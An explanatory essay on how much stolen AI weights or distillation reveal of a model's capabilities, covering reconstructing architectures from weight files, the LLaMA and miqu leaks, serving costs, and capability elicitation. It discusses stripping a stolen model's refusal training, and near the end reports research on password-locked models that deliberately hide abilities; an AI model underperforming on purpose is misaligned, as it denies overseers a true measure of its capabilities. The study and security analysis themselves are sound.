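# How much the theft or distillation of an AI model gives away of its capabilities

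## What can leak from an AI system, and what counts as copying its capabilities?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities lie in its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The company that trained it normally keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's answers, but capabilities can still leak. A thief can copy the file of weights. A customer can collect millions of answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation (the model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student). An engineer can take what they know to another employer. People call all of this "copying", though the thief, the customer and the new employer each get something very different.

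### How developers make and serve a model

Developers train a language model rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers set up a network of simple processing units in layers, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. The weights are the strengths of these connections. The architecture is the layout of the network, meaning which computations happen in what order, and engineers choose it before training. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the next step.

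Commercial developers publish little about the rest of the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published nearly everything about how they made two models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The larger model has 32 billion weights.

Pretraining came first and took longest. The team trained the larger network on 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code, teaching it to predict each token from the ones before it. They then did shorter runs on material chosen for maths, code and question answering, followed by long documents. All this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. The result was a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks.

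Next the team used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the base model to reproduce example answers, many of them with long written-out reasoning. There is little theory to guide this stage, so the team tried four learning rates (how far each batch of examples moves the weights) in parallel, on 256 processors each, for 36 hours, and then spent half a day testing and merging the results. After that, the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

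The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts maths problems, programming and other tasks, a scorer marks the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to make the Olmo 3 models, divides this work between a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. The generator takes most of the time and power.

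Other developers arrange the later training stages differently. Of the models compared in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then preference training, then a further alignment stage.

The whole Olmo 3 run lasted 56 days and would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That sum excludes the research behind the training recipe and some 4.9 million processor-hours that the team used on the Frontier supercomputer to generate synthetic training examples. The training itself took about 1.4 million processor-hours, but on different chips, so the two totals are not directly comparable. Olmo 3 is also a small model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

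Only about nine of those 56 days came after pretraining. Yet since the start of 2025, the gains in leading models have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size. Pretraining is the expensive part, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, already provide a respectable base for free. A copier may therefore need a leak to supply only what is added after pretraining.

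A finished model needs inference code to run. The code turns the user's text into tokens and passes them through the network, which returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (roughly 100,000 for Olmo). The code converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models trained for reasoning first produce a reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer, which providers now usually hide or summarise. A harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Customers buy the combination of model, inference code and harness, so a thief who has only the weights may get worse results from them than customers do.

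### What can leak

A model's weights are stored in one or more files. At two bytes per number, Olmo 3's 32 billion weights fill about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, puts the weights of frontier models in the terabytes. The size of the files gives defenders some chance of noticing when someone copies them out. Defenders have no such chance with the architecture, because an engineer can memorise it. Far more staff also need to know it, and RAND's team thought that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

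Anyone with an account can collect a model's outputs without breaking in, and some outputs reveal more than others. A final answer shows only the token chosen at each step, while logits show how strongly the model favoured every alternative, and a reasoning trace adds the steps leading to the answer. Someone copying a model can also use it to produce training material. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of harvesting such material from its Claude models, including written-out reasoning, grades for other answers, and tasks for reinforcement learning. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that copiers can also buy logs of other people's conversations instead of sending prompts themselves, and that this is harder to stop.

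Know-how can also leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the earlier RAND study, defines an "algorithmic insight" as any technique or design know-how that materially improves AI systems, including architectures, ways of cleaning data, fine-tuning methods and harnesses. One insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe is recorded in code and internal documentation and remembered by its developers, so it can leak through a break-in, by email or in conversation. Some of what the developers know is tacit, meaning that they use it but have not written it down, or cannot.

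| What leaks | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Everything that training put into the model | Training data and code, failed experiments, usually the inference code and harness |
| Part of the weights | Some of the learned numbers, perhaps some facts about the network's dimensions | A working model |
| Logits | The model's preference among all possible next tokens, for each prompt sent | The weights behind the scores; anything the prompts did not touch |
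| Final answers | Finished work on the prompts sent | The rejected alternatives, usually the reasoning; anything the prompts did not touch |
| Reasoning traces | Written steps towards an answer | The computation inside the network; the training that produced such steps |
| Code and documents | Architecture, settings, data recipes, tools, plans | The weights, the processors, whatever nobody wrote down |
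| People | Judgement, memory of what failed, the ability to adapt a method to new conditions | The files, the processors, the colleagues who knew the other parts |

The rows overlap in practice. An intruder in the company's network may take weights and code together, and a recruit may bring documents. The rows are still worth separating because people in public debates tend to use evidence about one row to draw conclusions about another.

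### Four things a copier may want

Whether a leak gives away a model depends on what the taker wants to do with it. Someone who wants to run the model without the owner's prices, monitoring or refusals needs the weights, the architecture, some inference code and enough processors to serve it.

Some adversaries want to learn what the system can do. A military rival might care more about whether a model can find a new class of software flaw than about owning the model. Finding out requires elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Having the complete weights helps, but an unskilled tester can still underestimate the model.

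Reproducing a system means training a new model to do what the original does. The copier can follow the original training recipe or distil the original's outputs. Both methods can achieve similar scores but leave the copier with very different knowledge of how those scores were achieved.

The most demanding aim is to build a successor that is better than the original. A copier who cannot do this has to steal again. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a copy that nobody can improve does not keep its value for long.

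A leak can serve one of these aims and be useless for another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers as the score and did much to turn base models into usable assistants. Suppose a rival had stolen its core techniques before anyone published them. The rival would not have gained a model it could run immediately, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on, provided it had the processors, data and engineers to train any. This is a thought experiment. No such theft is on record, and the RAND team did not try to measure what stolen insights are worth, but the reasoning seems right to the extent that the thief is already a capable developer.

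Qwen 3 32B is a public example of the reverse case. Alibaba released the model's final weights but, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, no base model of that size. For someone who only wants to run the model, this is as complete as a leak could be, but someone trying to reproduce it would lack the base model, the training data and the versions in between. These gaps cause problems even for experts. Researchers who experimented with reinforcement learning on open-weight models found cases in which rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right raised scores as much as true rewards did. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the earlier training data. Outsiders without that data have a hard time checking this, so they cannot be sure which part of the training raised the scores.

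### Measuring how much got through

For distillation there is a simple number, the share of the gap recovered. Let S0 be the student's score on some test before it trains on the teacher's outputs, S1 its score afterwards, and T the teacher's score on the same test. Then

G = (S1 − S0) / (T − S0)

Suppose a student's score rises from 40 to 64 while the teacher's is 80. The student has gained 24 of a possible 40 points, so G = 24/40 = 0.6, meaning it has closed 60% of the gap. Its score is now 80% of the teacher's (64/80), but it was already 50% before distillation. Subtracting S0 excludes the student's earlier ability from G, or at least the part that showed in its initial score.

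The formula has the same form as the "performance gap recovered" in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of the opposite situation, in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. The reference points differ, however. In that study, the floor is the weak supervisor's score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Its percentages therefore should not be compared directly with those from distillation experiments.

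G is unstable when T and S0 are close. If the teacher scores 42 and the student starts at 40, a one-point chance difference in the student's final score moves G by 50 percentage points. G is meaningless if the starting score is already above the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid in that case.

A bigger problem is that G describes performance on only one test, and results can differ widely between tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on the outputs of its much larger reasoning model, R1. Ettinger and colleagues compared this student with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 of the same size. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the student scored 70.3 and Alibaba's model 15.7. The student did worse on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys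 precise instructions (23.8 against 36.7), and on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of chat answers (26.2 against 81.9). These differences don't isolate the effect of distillation, because Alibaba's version had also been post-trained. Still, the mathematics scores alone would suggest that the student had gained a great deal from its teacher, while the chat scores alone would leave doubt that it had gained anything. G is negative on any test where the teacher scores higher than the original student and the student's score falls after distillation.

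Easy tests also overstate the student's abilities. On HumanEvalPlus, a set of short programming exercises, the same distilled model and the newer Qwen 3 32B score nearly the same, at 92.3 and 91.2. On LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems, the distilled model trails by almost 11 points. When scores approach a test's maximum, G moves towards 1 regardless of what the student has learned.

A student model, trained on another model's outputs, can perform well under conditions close to its training but badly outside them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained strong image classifiers on a weaker model's labels and tested them on photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student did worse than the weak model that had supplied its labels. These results come from image recognition with a weaker model as the teacher, so the numbers do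 not carry over to a distilled chatbot, but the same reason for caution applies.

A student model's gain from distillation may not all come from the teacher. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the far older GPT-2, it ended close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. The extra ability cannot have come from the labels; GPT-4 had it from pretraining, and the fine-tuning brought it out. Similarly, in distillation, a few thousand good answers may teach a base model little more than to finish its working and state a result, yet the whole rise would count toward G as ability taken from the teacher. An experimenter can check by training the same student on answers from another source, such as a weaker model, and measuring how much of the rise remains.

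## What can a thief do with a complete copy of the weights?

Making a model costs far more than running it, so a thief who takes the finished weights avoids most of the expense. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens. The thief still needs processors and the architecture. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, says in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, that the weights do not always reveal the exact architecture and that the thief also needs some skill in machine learning. He calls these needs "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is probably true for a state or a competent company, but any of them could stop an amateur.

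### Getting the file to run

A weight file is a list of tensors, which are blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions. According to one answer in the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, the file gives the size of every tensor and probably a useful name for each, and some files also record details of the architecture. For example, if the names run from "layer 0" to "layer 79" and the first tensor has 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns, an engineer who knows the transformer can tell that the network has 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and that it represents each token as 8,192 numbers.

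The file leaves other settings ambiguous. Attention works through parallel units called heads, and 64 heads of 128 numbers take up as much room as 128 heads of 64. The activation function, a simple curve that the network applies between its big multiplications, usually has no weights in the file. A thief can try the standard options and keep whichever predicts ordinary text best. This works if all the layers share one design, because the thief then has to guess each setting only once. If each of the 80 layers could independently use either of two functions, there would be 2^80 combinations, about a million billion billion, which is far too many to try.

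| What the thief needs | What the weight file gives away | What a wrong guess does |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers, width, vocabulary size | All of it, from names and shapes | The program stops, because the tensors do not fit |
| Number of attention heads | A short list of candidates | Incoherent or much worse text |
| Activation function | Usually nothing, but there are few standard ones | Anything from a slight loss to nonsense |
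| How the network marks word order | Often nothing, but there are few standard schemes | Text that may start well and get worse as it grows longer |
| Number of "experts" used per token, in models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks | How many experts exist, but not how many to use | Worse text, or wasted computation |
| Tokenizer | Only the size of the vocabulary | Nonsense |
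| Layout of a conversation | Little or nothing | Poor answers, or text that carries on from the question instead of answering it |

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them. Without it, the thief in the example knows that there are 128,000 tokens but not which piece of text each number stands for. Working that out from the weights would be like solving a cipher with 128,000 symbols. Stealing the tokenizer too would be much easier, since it is a small file and the developer needs it wherever text goes into the model.

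How much a wrong guess would damage the model is partly an open question. According to the forum answer, Claude was confident that a wrong activation function would obviously break the model, but the answer's writer suspects that language models are resilient enough that it "might just work". Neither tested it. Both could be right about different cases. Two common functions, GELU and SiLU, have almost the same curve, so swapping them would probably do less harm than using a very different one.

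A small mistake in setting up the stolen model may be worse for the thief than a large one, because a model that writes fluently does not look broken, even if it makes more errors than it should. The thief can check by asking the stolen model and the original the same questions and comparing the answers, but only if the original has been released.

Another commenter recalls that it took a fair amount of work to get Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, running properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. He guesses that reconstructing an undocumented model from named tensors could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas went into the model, which is too wide a range to plan with. He also thinks the situation is unrealistic, since thieves who can reach the weights can probably reach important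 parts of the code too. The inference code alone would settle nearly every row of the table.

### One copy or millions of users

The next requirement is memory. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1,000 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 500 GB at 4 bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 GB of memory, has 1,128 GB in total. The 8-bit version fits on one such server with 128 GB to spare, while a 16-bit version would need two. Rounding the weights to fewer bits makes them less precise, but often reduces the model's quality less than one might expect.

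The spare memory matters because the software stores some numbers for every token in a conversation, so as not to recompute them at each step. Take a trillion-weight model with 80 layers that stores two sets of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes each. Every token then needs

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about a third of a megabyte. The spare 128 GB holds roughly 390,000 tokens, enough for 39 simultaneous conversations of 10,000 tokens. With the weights at 4 bits there would be 628 GB free, enough for about 190. These sums ignore overheads, and real models vary, but one server can clearly support a small organisation.

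Running the model would not be expensive either. At $2 per processor-hour, the price used earlier to estimate the cost of the Olmo 3 run (on a slightly older chip), eight processors cost $16 an hour, or about $140,000 for a year of continuous use. A thief with a particular task in mind may need far less than a year. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost around $85 at Anthropic's advertised prices.

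Copying the weights again is free, but each running copy needs its own processors, so serving the public would take far more hardware than private use. Ten million users who each generate 10,000 tokens a day need 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million every second. If one eight-processor server produced 2,000 tokens a second (an assumption, since speed depends heavily on the model and the software), the thief would need almost 600 servers with more than 4,600 processors, and more to handle busy hours. At RAND's upper limit of half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost $500,000 a day.

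### Two leaks: LLaMA and miqu

Two large language models have leaked publicly, which provides some evidence of what outsiders do with them. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023 and distributed it to selected researchers, according to Manson. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to Future Timeline's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model, in a report carried in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

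Outsiders had it running within a day. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post of 4 March by David Rose, who had loaded the smallest model in about 22 GB of graphics memory. Analytics India Magazine puts the figure at close to 30 GB before compression. Either amount required a very good graphics card. The difference is probably due to precision, since seven billion weights take up 14 GB at two bytes each and 28 GB at four.

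That changed on 10 March, a week after the leak, when Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program meant to run LLaMA on a MacBook. It used 4-bit weights, which shrank the 7-billion-parameter model to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Simon Willison, a programmer, ran the smaller model on his laptop that night and the larger one the next morning, as he describes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023). Meta claimed that the 13-billion model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Willison had expected to wait years before he could run a model like GPT-3 on his own hardware, since GPT-3 would have needed several processors costing over $8,000 each.

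By 12 March someone had the 7-billion-parameter model running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March someone else had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, or nearly an hour for a hundred-word answer. Both were too slow for practical use, but they show how little hardware a small model needs to run at all.

A laboratory at Stanford then released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. Accounts of the leak often mention Alpaca, but Meta was giving LLaMA to academic researchers anyway, so Stanford may not have needed the leaked copy. The llama.cpp project is better evidence of a leak's effects, because it made the files useful to people whom Meta had never approved. Meta also benefited from the leak. Manson quotes the remark that the company had gained "an entire planet's worth of free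 labor", because most open-source work was now building on its architecture.

The second leak came from Mistral, a French AI company. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that people guessed where the model came from because it was listed as using Mistral's prompt format. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

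In community tests reported in The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, miqu mostly equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly released model. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model, and in one it came second only to GPT-4. These quick tests by enthusiasts hardly settle how good the model was, but they suggest that the compressed copy kept most of the original's ability.

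Before Mensch's confirmation, another outsider had converted the files back to an uncompressed format. The conversion cannot restore the precision lost in rounding, but it makes a model easier to train further. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, predicted that fine-tuned versions of miqu might soon beat GPT-4.

Both leaked models were easy to get running. Meta had published a paper on LLaMA, and Mistral had built miqu on a model whose architecture was public, so outsiders had little to guess. The models were also small by today's standards. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 GB, while one with a trillion takes up 500 GB. The leaks are good evidence that outsiders can get a documented model working in hours or days and that its owner cannot get it back. But we can't infer much from them about how long it would take to run an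 undocumented model with an unusual architecture, because the thief would have to work out the kind of details that Meta published for LLaMA in 2023.

### The developer's safeguards

A company that sells access to a model can monitor requests, block some of them with separate filtering software, ban customers, or withdraw the model altogether. These controls depend on requests passing through the company's servers, so they no longer apply when someone else runs the weights. A stolen copy keeps the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI describes such training as often easily reversible by anyone who has the weights. Nevo likewise concludes that almost nothing stops the holder from abusing the model.

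Tests of open-weight models, whose holders are in the same position as a thief, suggest that a model's built-in safeguards would do little to stop misuse. AISI says safeguards barely hindered its cyber evaluations of recent open-weight models. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A closed model's refusals might be harder to overcome, but its developer also relies on filters outside the model, which a thief would not have.

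Having the weights is also more convenient than being a customer. Nobody else sees the thief's prompts, and nobody can raise the price, change the model or retire it. The thief can train the model further for a special purpose and collect as many answers and logits as the hardware will produce, without the fees or risk of a ban that a customer would face when distilling it.

### How a copy loses value

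A stolen copy works as well after a year as it did on the first day, but by then there are better models. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until the middle of 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

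A stolen copy of the best model is still an excellent model when it loses first place after seven weeks. The frontier moves 14 points a year, or about 1.9 points in seven weeks. Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model, GPT-5.5, is more than five times as wide, from 155.4 to 165.8.

It is more telling to compare the stolen model with what the thief could have downloaded for free. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. The months and points don't match neatly, since 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year would take almost seven months. One likely reason is that the best closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can match last month's best closed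 model but be many points behind one that a company has just released.

Suppose open models match a closed model L months after its release, and a thief steals the closed model t months after its release. For L − t months, the thief has a more capable model than anyone can download. If the lag is four months, this advantage lasts two months for a model stolen two months after release and seven months for one stolen three months before release (t = −3). Those extra months could matter a lot to buyers of stolen weights and to anyone deciding how much effort to put into a theft.

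Everything here depends on L, and the newer estimates differ:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Days taken to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |

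AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it did about as well as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it rests on fewer tests. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. Later in the year of the GLM-5.2 tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. The two institutes use different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has grown again.

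The general gap may be growing, however. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the same model scores 47 on another composite index, from the company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that hurt the Chinese models. The article forecasts that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make distillation harder.

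All such figures may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap closer to eight. So the best guess for L is probably between three and nine months, and it could be longer for an ability that arrived in a sudden jump. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match the leap in cyber skill it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

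A thief with only a consumer graphics card cannot run a stolen trillion-weight model at a useful speed, but can expect that within about a year a free model of similar general ability will run on the card. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on such a card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

How much ageing matters also depends on how the copy is used. Nevo grants that it matters for competition between countries, though he thinks a theft might still give an attacker years of advantage. With open-weight models this close behind, that looks too long for any thief who can download and run them. Ageing matters much less for misuse, his main worry, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

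Even for misuse, however, a stolen copy that can find flaws in today's software becomes less useful as defenders fix those flaws, perhaps with the help of newer models. AISI describes the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A theft shortens that time, so it can do lasting harm even if anyone could have downloaded an equally good model six months later.

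### How much a theft is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a frontier model's weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run, fine-tune and profit from the model without doing any research. Banerjee is more sceptical. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, he lists the reasons someone might steal weights and finds several of them weak.

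He thinks that selling access to a stolen model would not be profitable. A state such as Russia lacks the processors and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices, and if the stolen model were better than anything on the market, its owner could release it and undercut the thief. Selling the weights to another state might bring in $100 million or more, but he doubts that too, because the buyer would also lack processors and could soon download a model nearly as good. He also doesn't expect the thief to learn much about how to build models, because weights reveal little beyond the architecture.

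A public service running the stolen model would also be easy to recognise. Banerjee notes that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspected copy. Mistral's watermark suggests that companies think about this. A thief who keeps the model private avoids this kind of detection.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. Banerjee's doubts are mostly about making money, which takes thousands of processors and a lead over competitors. RAND's claim holds for a group that wants a few copies for its own purposes. One server is enough for that, and Banerjee agrees that a thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. A shortage of processors limits how much work the stolen model can do at once, but not how difficult that work can be. If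 a thief already has a large stock of processors, the benefit of the theft depends on how much better the stolen model is than the thief's own. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Banerjee makes one clear exception to his scepticism, for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He argues that if a company had a model that made its own research five times faster, a lagging country could steal it, use it the same way and perhaps overtake the leaders. The thief would avoid the loss of value by using the copy to build its replacement before it went out of date. But this use also demands the most of the thief. AI research needs processors to run both the experiments and the model that proposes them, and people who can tell a good result from a bad one. A thief who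 has only the weights could therefore gain much less than the fivefold speedup of a company that already has these resources.

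## What does a captured copy tell its holder about what the original can do?

A rival could test what a model can do as a customer, but only through the owner's filters, usually without seeing the full reasoning, and at the risk of a ban for asking the most interesting questions. Someone with the weights can ask anything as often as the hardware allows, read the full reasoning, and fine-tune the model to see whether a little training brings out more capabilities.

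A rival learns more from the copy's successes than from its failures, though. If the copy finds a new software flaw, the original can find it too, because they have the same weights. But a failure doesn't show that the original lacks the ability, because the rival may have asked in the wrong way.

### Success proves more than failure

Take a single task, and let S(h) be the rate at which the model succeeds when a tester uses method h, meaning a particular prompt, harness and amount of fine-tuning. The rival wants to know the model's ability A, the best rate that any available method would reach:

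A = max S(h), over all methods h

Nobody can try every method, so the best rate found so far is only a lower bound on A. Finding a better method can raise that bound, but failures can't show that A is low, however many there are.

Unlimited private testing does remove one source of doubt, the possibility that the model failed only through bad luck. If a rival makes 20 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate with that method could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). After 1,000 attempts with no success, it could be no higher than 0.3%. This matters because an attacker often needs only one success, and a 1% success rate gives a 63% chance of at least one in 100 attempts. A state could easily afford 1,000 attempts, which would cost $85,000 at the $85 price given earlier for one run at a simulated network attack. But those failures would all come from a single method, and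 a better harness might have succeeded on the first attempt.

A score can also be too high if the training data contained the test questions, and a thief who has only the weights cannot check whether it did.

### One model, two scores

Results from ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 showed how much the method matters. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules by trying things, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

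The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and leaves the model to write down whatever it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by summarising them, which OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
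|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

A tester who used only the Standard harness on low effort would have recorded 17.5% for a model that can score 99.9%. Spending more would not have helped, since the better harness was cheaper at every setting. Astra also scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning turned off, which is odd because there should have been little reasoning to keep. Compaction may account for most of the improvement, but ARC Prize published results only for the two features together.

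OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's official score of 7.8% puzzled them because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. When they looked at its attempts, they found that the harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol kept having to work out the game again. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced a sixth as much output. They put the average human tester's score at 48%.

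ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support OpenAI's point, even though OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between companies. But a rival trying to learn what a model can do at its best needs a harness fitted to that model.

Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to mistakes. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. On the same harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, still a large jump. An intelligence agency that tested each new model in whatever harness was available could misjudge the owner's progress in the same way.

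Unlike ARC Prize, a thief running the weights could read the reasoning that OpenAI hides from customers and could easily keep it between moves. But the thief would have to realise that this mattered, and the low scores puzzled even people at OpenAI. If the model has been released, the thief can compare results with the owner's published scores, and a large shortfall suggests that something is wrong with the set-up. The thief cannot make this check on an unreleased model.

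### Abilities that ordinary tests miss

Some abilities may stay hidden in any harness until someone trains the model to show them. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) deliberately built models with hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They collected answers to the same problems from a weak model and a strong one, then fine-tuned a model to give the strong model's answers when a password stood at the beginning and end of the prompt, and the weak model's answers otherwise. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" To make sure only the right password worked, they put a wrong one in 80% of the other prompts and none in the rest.

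Anyone testing such a model without the password would think it was weak, however many questions they asked. Fine-tuning often restored the strong answers without the password, sometimes with only a few good examples, and the team's choice of password made very little difference. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do.

Good example answers made the tester's job easier in this experiment. A thief who wants to know whether a model can do something that none of the thief's own experts can do has no examples to train it on. Reinforcement learning could still work, since it needs only a way to score the model's attempts. Scoring whether a program breaks into a test computer is easy, but scoring whether a research plan is any good is much harder. The experimenters had also put the hidden ability there themselves, and abilities that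 a model has but happens not to use might be easier or harder to bring out.

Even a very thorough test goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use finished models. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed several of these in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, including giving a model tools, prompting it better, choosing the best of several answers, and fine-tuning it on generated data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more training computation would be needed to get the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and reaching 60 without it would take five times the training computation, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

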